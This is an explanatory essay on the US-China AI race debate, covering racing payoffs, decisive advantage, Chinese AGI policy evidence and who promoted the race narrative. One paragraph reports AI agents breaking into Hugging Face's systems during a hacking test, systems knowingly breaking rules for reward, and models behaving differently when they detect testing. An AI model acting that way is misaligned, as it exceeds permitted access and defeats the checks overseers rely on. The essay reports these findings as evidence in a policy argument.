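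The payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who intend them only to rank the outcomes. They conclude from the last version that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if a dominant strategy has to be better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, your country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, your country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is never worse and sometimes better, and a government that thought it had no influence over its rival would still race.

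The case against racing therefore depends on the rival's response. Let p be the chance that the rival races if you hold back, and q the chance that it races if you race. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Holding back is better when

3(1 − p) > 3 − 2q, which simplifies to q > 1.5p.

The last column of the table applies the same method to each version, with p at 20%. Even with the payoffs that advocates favour, racing can be a mistake if it is likely enough to provoke a rival who would otherwise have held back. But with the payoffs in the last row, racing is always better once p is above two-thirds, because q cannot exceed 100%.

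This makes the self-fulfilling prophecy essential to the argument against racing. It also explains why, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates usually say that China would race regardless of what America did. If they are right, p is close to 1 and the calculation favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because governments still invest relatively little in the most advanced AI and many leading models are free to download.

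Rendall and colleagues say that holding back could be right even against a determined rival, because human extinction might be much worse than the rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race should fall below 0, and a country would do better to let the other side win than to join in. Comparing these outcomes is partly a moral judgement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think the same way about AI would accept a more than one-in-ten chance of losing control of it. Amodei himself has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%.

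### How decisive the advantage would be

If being first brings no decisive advantage, there is much less reason to take such risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would provide one. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's systems, but could do much less against a rival whose systems are only slightly behind. The leader would need a large gap, which might be hard to keep for several reasons.

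One is that following is usually cheaper than leading. A company that is behind can train its system on the answers a better system gives to customers, a method known as distillation. Spies can also steal a finished model. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the highest level would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. In the earlier example, a three-month lead became 30 months' worth of progress, but a rival that can steal or copy each new system within one month falls only about ten months' worth behind.

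The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says he is sceptical about a decisive advantage because Chinese developers stay so close behind. The Asia Society points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

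The nuclear comparison has a weakness, since atomic bombs could not design better bombs. If AI can improve itself fast enough, a four-year lead, or perhaps even a four-month one, could be permanent. Whether a lead would be decisive therefore depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid self-improvement would make the AI harder to control. If its owners lost control, no country would have the advantage.

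In *Winning arms races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and have urgent reason to copy or steal it. To prevent this, the winner would have to stop their programmes by threats or force, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its own short nuclear monopoly. Aschenbrenner hoped that China would accept a deal once it saw that it could not win, but such a deal works only if China believes the threat behind it.

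Chinese leaders might also attack rather than wait to lose the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first, so a stronger case for racing also means a more dangerous race.

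Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a country seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, more likely to end in war. A government that did not believe AI would give a decisive advantage would have little reason to attack or to race.

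In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using this danger to create stability by having each power threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, so that none would start one. Schmidt had been warning audiences about Chinese dominance in AI in 2017. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but would probably work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that a saboteur could find. If cyberattacks stopped working, governments would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and one might strike the wrong building.

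### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety is the part of his argument that a reader worried about safety would find hardest to reject. The way alignment research works also supports it, because researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and future systems may do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

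Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have several replies. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before more powerful ones replace them. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to release, and these are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping. Alignment would not prevent every catastrophe. A dictator could misuse a perfectly obedient AI, and a frightened rival could start a war over it. Laws and agreements against such dangers take time to negotiate, and faster computers do little to speed up the negotiations.

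These replies work against the case for a sprint, in which a country goes as fast as it can, but less well against the case for gaining a lead and using it to slow down. A country can widen its lead by holding its rival back, without giving up time for safety at home. Amodei's support for export controls on advanced chips follows this logic. Babic and Wong report that Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, says the controls have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking.

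The shrinking gap between the two countries' models suggests that the controls have not preserved America's lead in AI itself, though the gap might have shrunk faster without them. The policy has also not been tested consistently, because Washington has loosened the controls several times, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not always behaved as if it were in a race.

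Even if such a policy succeeded, the leader might not use its lead to work on safety. The record so far is discouraging. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT put it ahead, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team the following year and, according to press reports, never kept the promise. OpenAI was worried about American competitors, so a national lead over China gave it no reason to slow down. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is among American companies, none of them can use the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to "cash in" unless the government makes them all slow down together.

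Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would treat international safety rules as an important goal, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also question his assumption that an American victory would protect freedom. Whoever controlled superintelligence in Washington would have the same tools for coercion and manipulation that he feared Beijing would have, and could use them on Americans.

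A country may get some of the benefits of a lead without having one. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The premises in 2026

Two years after Aschenbrenner wrote, the claim that AGI is near looks much stronger. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Critics of racing now gain little by arguing that AGI is too distant to matter, and most of those discussed here have not made that argument.

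Whether AI can improve itself quickly is less certain. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI engineers now rely heavily on AI to write their code. But AI could make research much faster for a while, and then progress could slow because chips or energy run short or because each improvement is harder than the last. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they affect an economy or an army.

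The decisive strategic advantage is still the most doubtful premise. The small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 makes it harder to believe in a lasting lead. Yet the theory predicts that a small gap could suddenly become a large one, so the fact that the gap has stayed small so far does not refute it. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors expect competition to intensify as AGI approaches, but the contributors disagree about the consequences. Miles Brundage warned that unbridled competition "invites disaster", while Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

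In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also cite OpenAI's own report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as evidence that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Both findings make a sprint more dangerous and time for safety work more valuable, and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead in order to have that time.

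By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, but that month President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

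## 2025–2026: The evidence on whether China is racing to AGI

The case against an American sprint is much stronger if China is not already racing to AGI. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that it was not. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there were no signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Since then, China has adopted a new five-year plan, and several of its leading AI companies have said they are trying to build AGI.

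If the Chinese government were racing to AGI, it would probably name AGI as a goal and spend very large sums on it. It would concentrate much of the country's computing power in a few projects, hide its best work from foreigners, and give up other goals to go faster. Such sacrifices would be the strongest sign of a race because they are hard to fake, while stated goals would be the weakest because governments often announce plans they never fund. Chinese companies could race without the government doing any of this, as American companies do, so their aims are weak evidence of the government's.

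### What Beijing has said it wants

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It is a plan to bring AI into manufacturing, scientific research, consumer products and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal for 2030 as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. According to Transformer, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

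Officials were still focused on adoption at the end of 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries at over 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The NDRC's priorities for new projects included mining, work at heights and disaster response. The industry ministry put AI use among large manufacturers at just over 30%, according to Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026). The gap between the two figures suggests how loosely "adoption" can be defined, since a factory with one chatbot might count. The ministry also valued the AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. If it measures the industry as the 2017 plan did, China has passed its 2030 target four years early.

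China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026 and covers 2026 to 2030, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", Transformer reports. By VandeHei's count, the plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and computing power has its own chapter. AGI is now in the country's most important economic document, but a promise to "explore" it doesn't commit the government to a date or a budget.

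The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, makes such passages harder to interpret because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or only a model that can do many different tasks.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case on the other side. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that Beijing pursues AGI and adoption together because each helps the other. Adoption brings economic growth and political support, while frontier research gives China a general AI that no foreign government can withhold.

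His best evidence comes from local government. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, create public training data and look for "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed five kinds of AGI research it wanted, including brain-inspired systems and AI with a physical body. These programmes show that some Chinese officials have adopted AGI as a goal and are paying for research into it.

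But the sums Johnson mentions are small compared with the Manhattan Project. Anhui's competition attracted more than 300 teams, and some winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, and the same share of China's GDP would be about $80 billion.

Johnson's reading of the national documents is less convincing. He treats the AI+ Initiative as proof that the party leadership has made AGI a goal, but he himself calls the capabilities he lists from it, such as AI agents and models for scientific research, "AGI-adjacent". In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both general and industry-specific large models. Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but a general model could be any capable chatbot. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese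 term for AGI, yet a phrase he quotes from the 2017 plan's list of research topics contains it. The term's appearance in later documents therefore does not prove much.

Xi Jinping's remarks fit either view. According to China Brief's *China's AI Ambitions* (2025), he called AI a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation in April 2025 and urged the Politburo to win the advantage in it. A leader might say this because he expected AGI, or because he wanted Chinese factories and hospitals to use AI before those in other countries did.

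### What Chinese companies have said they want

The companies have spoken much more plainly about AGI. In a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes across as devoted to building it. The American journalist Derek Thompson discusses the leak in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a survey of expert opinion, and finds that experts are becoming less certain that China is not serious about AGI. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told him that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other Chinese companies have talked to investors about self-improving AI.

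Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic's progress towards self-improving AI. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) quotes both remarks in the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence*, and has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

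Executives have reasons to exaggerate. Liang was speaking to investors, and Alibaba sells the computing power that anyone building AGI would need. But American executives have the same reasons, and critics of the race narrative generally believe their claims to be building AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI was "being run between U.S. companies". By late 2026 that description was too narrow, because several Chinese companies had joined the race, though with far less money.

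Beijing did not necessarily send them. Johnson cites Wu's remark as a sign of what the party-state believes, but the Asia Society says that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. It describes Chinese AI companies as fierce competitors that are mostly trying to survive, but accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks a vital interest is at stake.

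Chorzempa adds that the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions for alignment and security. This affects whether an American pause would hand China the lead. A company that relies on the leader's discoveries could catch up during a pause, but would then have to make the next advance itself and might slow down. If it did take the lead, it would be a dangerous leader, because it would have done little safety work of its own.

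### Money and computing power

American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, according to the Asia Society, which describes China's build-out as a fraction of that size. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

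Zhipu is not representative of China, because its largest rivals are divisions of rich companies that can pay for data centres out of profits. Alibaba, a better example, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and it has since said it will spend more. The original plan came to only about $18 billion a year, and cheaper Chinese labour and electricity can't explain so large a gap with American spending. Much of the money in both countries also pays for ordinary customer services, so the totals are better evidence of the means to build AGI than of the wish to build it.

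Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which it calls necessary for a serious state-led AGI effort of the kind Silicon Valley has in mind. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe policies that supply computing power and data to small and medium-sized firms as well as large ones. A government in a hurry to build AGI would instead take chips away from small firms to train one enormous model.

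However, Beijing is building networks that could make such a step easier. In November 2026, three agencies issued a plan to improve the connections within and between computing centres to support AI applications across the country, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). Better connections would also help a government that later wanted to use several centres for one project, though it would still need enough advanced chips.

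### Secrecy

Chinese companies give away some of their best AI models. In summer 2026, Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, call it the largest open model in the world. If the Chinese government expected such a model to bring lasting dominance, it would be unlikely to let a company give it to rivals. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

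Openness among well-known companies does not rule out a secret state project. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) notes that Mao's government concealed its nuclear and missile programmes and built whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide them. An AI project might be easier to hide. Nobody outside China has a high-confidence estimate of the country's AI computing power, because satellite photographs of data centres do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

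If China were sprinting to AGI, it would find researchers harder to hide than chips. It has a limited number of leading AI researchers, who tend to know one another and have often worked abroad. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and travelling, their colleagues would notice. Belfield told people to look for this as one of the signs of a sprint.

China's approach may be changing. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Some Chinese companies have also begun to keep models closed, but they do so to make money, as OpenAI does. A government order to limit access would be much stronger evidence of a race than a company's decision to charge for its product.

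### What Beijing has been willing to give up

Beijing's treatment of American chips is the best evidence of its priorities. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. According to the Asia Society, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the first half of 2026 suggested that none had been sold. Nvidia's chips are far better than China's own, so the government was slowing Chinese laboratories. If it had believed that AGI would arrive within two or three years and settle the balance of power, it would presumably have told them to buy as many chips as they could.

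Beijing may have had other motives, such as protecting Huawei from competition. It may also have expected Washington to cut off the supply again and wanted Chinese companies to learn to manage without Nvidia, which would make sense if it were preparing for a long race. The decision is therefore good evidence against a sprint to AGI, but not against a slower effort to get there with Chinese chips.

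In guidelines issued in October 2026, the party and the cabinet told officials to avoid bubbles, "blind investment" and rushes into high-tech sectors, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. Officials responsible for large losses would have to answer for them. The party and the cabinet also backed breakthroughs in AI theory and promised to use China's state-led "new nationwide system" to speed up landmark products. The leadership evidently wants better AI, but it still cares about wasted money, a concern that governments tend to drop in a crash programme.

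Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. He thinks they value it for its uses in many industries, whereas Americans judge each new development by how close it brings AGI.

### How far Chinese models trail

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months. Later estimates range from about two to six months.

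| Date | Source | How far Chinese models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months |
| First half of 2026 | Asia Society | About 2–3 months |
| September 2026 | VandeHei | About 6 months |

There is no agreed way to measure the gap, so these figures do not show that it shrank and then grew. VandeHei, who took his figure from the think tank CSIS, admits that there is no "rock-solid" method and that every new model changes the estimates. In June 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so even if he was right, the lag could have been almost nine months, longer than any in the table. Comparisons of public models can also understate the American lead when American companies hold back their most powerful systems.

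Even a precise measurement of the gap between American and Chinese AI would be weak evidence of whether China intends to race to AGI. In 1946 the Soviet Union was years behind the United States in atomic weapons and racing as hard as it could. A company can also stay close behind the leader without any government plan. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 would have looked much the same whether or not Xi wanted AGI.

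### What a shortage of chips can hide

China spends less than the United States on data centres, prefers efficient models and is very interested in robots. A government with no interest in AGI might behave like this, but so might one that wanted AGI and could not get enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals.

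The shortage may also have influenced what Chinese researchers think AGI is. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, says they tend to expect AGI to develop gradually, through machines that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden advance in software. She warns that if each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, neither may recognise what the other is building.

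A search for giant data centres could miss a Chinese AGI programme that doesn't rely on them. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University report, found that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring ways to reach AGI by giving AI a body. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. In December 2026 China's industry ministry promised to prepare for brain-inspired AI and for "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

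This is evidence that the Chinese state supports AGI research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke gave it little attention. But it is weak evidence of a race, because Beijing has set no deadline for the research and has reasons unrelated to AGI to fund much of it. China has a huge manufacturing sector and an ageing population, and more than half the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there, so it would want better robots anyway.

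### Whether chip controls changed Chinese policy

American export controls have clearly affected Chinese policy on chips. The Asia Society says they have sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, which are still one to two generations behind the best Western chips. The government has also pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. But the drafters of the 2017 plan had already complained about the lack of high-end chips, and China Brief describes a drive for self-reliance that began well before the controls of October 2022.

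The controls' effect on Chinese interest in AGI is much less clear, because each step China took has an explanation that does not involve American policy. The Beijing institute for general AI opened two years before the controls. The city's AGI measures came in May 2023, seven months after the controls, but also six months after the release of ChatGPT, which would have excited Chinese officials whatever the US had done. By the time Xi addressed the Politburo in April 2025, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier.

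There is little sign that American pressure has turned Beijing towards AGI, which counts against the view that race rhetoric is already a self-fulfilling prophecy. US export controls may even have made a Chinese sprint to AGI less likely for now, by denying China the chips it would need. But they have also given China's leaders a grievance. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Xi condemned "placing one country's security over that of others" at an AI conference in July 2026, and interprets this as a jab at the controls.

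### What Chinese officials said in autumn 2026

When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Beijing dismissed the idea. The state-run *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still months or more behind, and some thought any threat to humanity was a long way off.

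That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. This is the closest that a senior Chinese official has come to the American race narrative. But a security minister's job is to look for foreign threats, and Chen was worried about what other countries might do to China with AI. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that he warned of influence campaigns against the Communist Party and of American models that could endanger Chinese infrastructure. A country might fear such attacks without expecting anyone to reach AGI.

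In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an article warning of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Chinese regulators had already written in a 2024 safety framework that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control, and in 2025 they added that its intelligence might leap suddenly.

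It is therefore no longer safe to assume that people in Beijing regard superintelligence as an American fantasy. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would race once its leaders "woke up" to AGI. So far, writers who discuss superintelligence in official publications have presented it as a danger to be controlled, and have called for neither racing to build it nor slowing down. But a leader who came to believe in an intelligence explosion would have reason both to fear it and to try to reach it first.

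### How quickly Beijing could change course

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim was still a fair description of the Chinese government in December 2026. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI, but it puts most of its effort into adoption and supports AGI research as one project among many. It has not spent the money or given up the other goals that a sprint to AGI would require. The claim no longer fits China's leading AI companies, several of which say they want AGI and are working towards it with the resources they have. A hidden state programme is possible, but it would need chips and researchers that China does not have to spare.

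Beijing could change its policy within months, for example by ordering companies to stop publishing their models, taking over their computing power and restricting their researchers' travel. ChinaTalk's staff tried to predict what will happen when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Four of them put the chance that the state would keep the full model for itself and give the public a weakened version at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. They follow Chinese AI for a living, so their disagreement is a good indication of how uncertain Beijing's next step is.

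Building the capacity for a sprint would take longer. China has plenty of electricity, and BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects it to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. But it could not quickly make up for years of lower spending on data centres, and its own chips are still well behind Nvidia's. If its leaders decided to race, the quickest way to get more computing power would be to let Chinese companies buy every American chip that Washington allowed them. A sudden rise in Beijing's approvals of Nvidia chip purchases would therefore be a better early warning than further speeches about winning the advantage in AI.

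## 2026: The study of who promoted the race claim

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper partly explained why so many Americans came to believe that Beijing was sprinting to AGI, even if it was not. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he wrote that many of the people promoting the race "stand to benefit from it directly", through investment, looser regulation and other kinds of influence. In April 2026 he published a longer study of the question, *When the Chips Are Down*, with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer. The study covers 2017 to 2025 and is due to appear in the Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs, a journal with editors in Cambridge and Hong Kong.

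Others had made the charge before. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, wrote in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that mixing economic and security goals in the name of a race with China was "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it won them support from their own government and perhaps from others. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors went further by tracing the claim through particular campaigns. In Transformer, Liu described many of these campaigns, with examples from congressional testimony, advertisements, company submissions and press reports. She writes that some advocates are no doubt "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want government contracts, looser rules or a return on their investments.

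### How the meaning of winning changed

In Liu's account, the race claim has had three phases. After China published its 2017 plan, technology companies used the claim to resist regulation, and defence contractors used it to sell AI to the Pentagon. Under President Biden, officials came to fear that China would reach AGI first, and they tried to deny it the chips it would need. Under President Trump, several senior officials doubted that AGI was near, so winning came to mean getting AI widely adopted. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

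Americans thus kept the conclusion that America must beat China even though their reasons for it had completely changed. This would be expected if they had settled on the conclusion first. David Edelman said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the American race looked to him like "a rationalization of policy". But the officials who feared a Chinese AGI in 2023 were mostly not the ones who dismissed the idea in 2025. The new government and its advisers might simply have disagreed with the old one.

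The new advisers had commercial ties that suited the new definition. Liu lists David Sacks's investments in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data and software to AI developers and the military. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the chip controls and were looking for customers abroad, and a race for diffusion gave them a patriotic reason to sell there.

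### What the speakers asked for

The table shows the main episodes that Liu describes between 2018 and 2025.

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | Facebook, which was facing calls for privacy rules |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more research money, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Companies selling AI to the government |
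| 2022 | Biden administration officials | Controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | No obvious company at the time; chip sellers lost business |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety testing | AI developers and their investors |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data | OpenAI |

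Zuckerberg was testifying to the Senate because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Two years earlier he had jogged in Tiananmen Square, which Liu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. His sudden concern about Chinese competitors looks opportunistic. Even so, Chinese companies were by then among the world's best at facial recognition, and in the same answer he accepted that American companies should get special consent before using it.

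Defence contractors had the most direct interest in promoting the race claim. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir has won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that America must win "the AI War".

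The 2021 commission had more authority because Congress had set it up, although many of its members came from the industry. Its report warned that America was unprepared. When an interviewer on the Hoover Institution's *The Pacific Century* asked Schmidt why, he pointed to "a new focused competitor in the form of China". Companies that sell AI to the government had good reason to welcome the commission's spending proposals. But American manufacturers would lose some of their best customers under its proposed controls on chipmaking equipment, so the report did not serve only the industry's interests.

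SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their assembly members that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. It is hard to know how much the China argument influenced the veto, especially since, according to Responsible Statecraft, the bill's opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments.

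People in Washington believe that the China argument works. Marc Andreessen has claimed that politicians who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works", and Samm Sacks told Liu it was an open secret that mentioning China gets things done. But Andreessen was describing his own persuasiveness, and Hashim was inferring that the argument works from how often lobbyists use it, though lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail.

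OpenAI's submission to the White House in 2025, when officials were drafting the AI Action Plan, mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. Some proposals did relate to China. Building more data centres gives a country more compute, which matters in any version of the race. The copyright request is harder to defend this way. OpenAI's dispute was with American authors and publishers, and it would have wanted to win even if China had no AI companies. Chinese developers may gain something by ignoring copyright, but officials should be wary when a company uses the same argument for everything it wants.

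By then, few politicians needed persuading that the US was in an AI race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of the race framing, quotes a Senate hearing from that May. The Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

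### Where the 2022 chip controls came from

The chip controls of October 2022 affected China's AI industry more than any of the other measures, and corporate lobbying explains them least well. Liu cites a *WIRED* report that traces the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked with Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, later advised the White House on technology.

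Liu also traces the network's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET and RAND. It also helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and government agencies. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder joined Anthropic in 2025.

This is good evidence that a small group of like-minded people had great influence, but weak evidence that anyone was seeking profit. That August, Nvidia had warned investors that new licence requirements could cost it about $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter. Anthropic did not yet have a product on the market, and a job someone took there in 2025 can't explain a policy made three years earlier.

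Officials also had reasons of their own. The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. Officials could have reached this view without any lobbying, by reading about China's military plans. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy could provoke a conflict, but he too describes its aim as slowing Chinese developers. In their review of the cold-war framing, He and Heeks likewise gave the leading role to officials and policy commentators.

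Liu thinks fear of AGI was part of the motive, but that fear spread among senior officials mainly after ChatGPT's release, a month after the controls. So the belief in a race to AGI probably did more to keep the controls in place than to start them.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

The study came out in April 2026, and its coverage ends in 2025. The events of May 2026 are therefore a useful test of its argument, because the authors could not have chosen them to support it.

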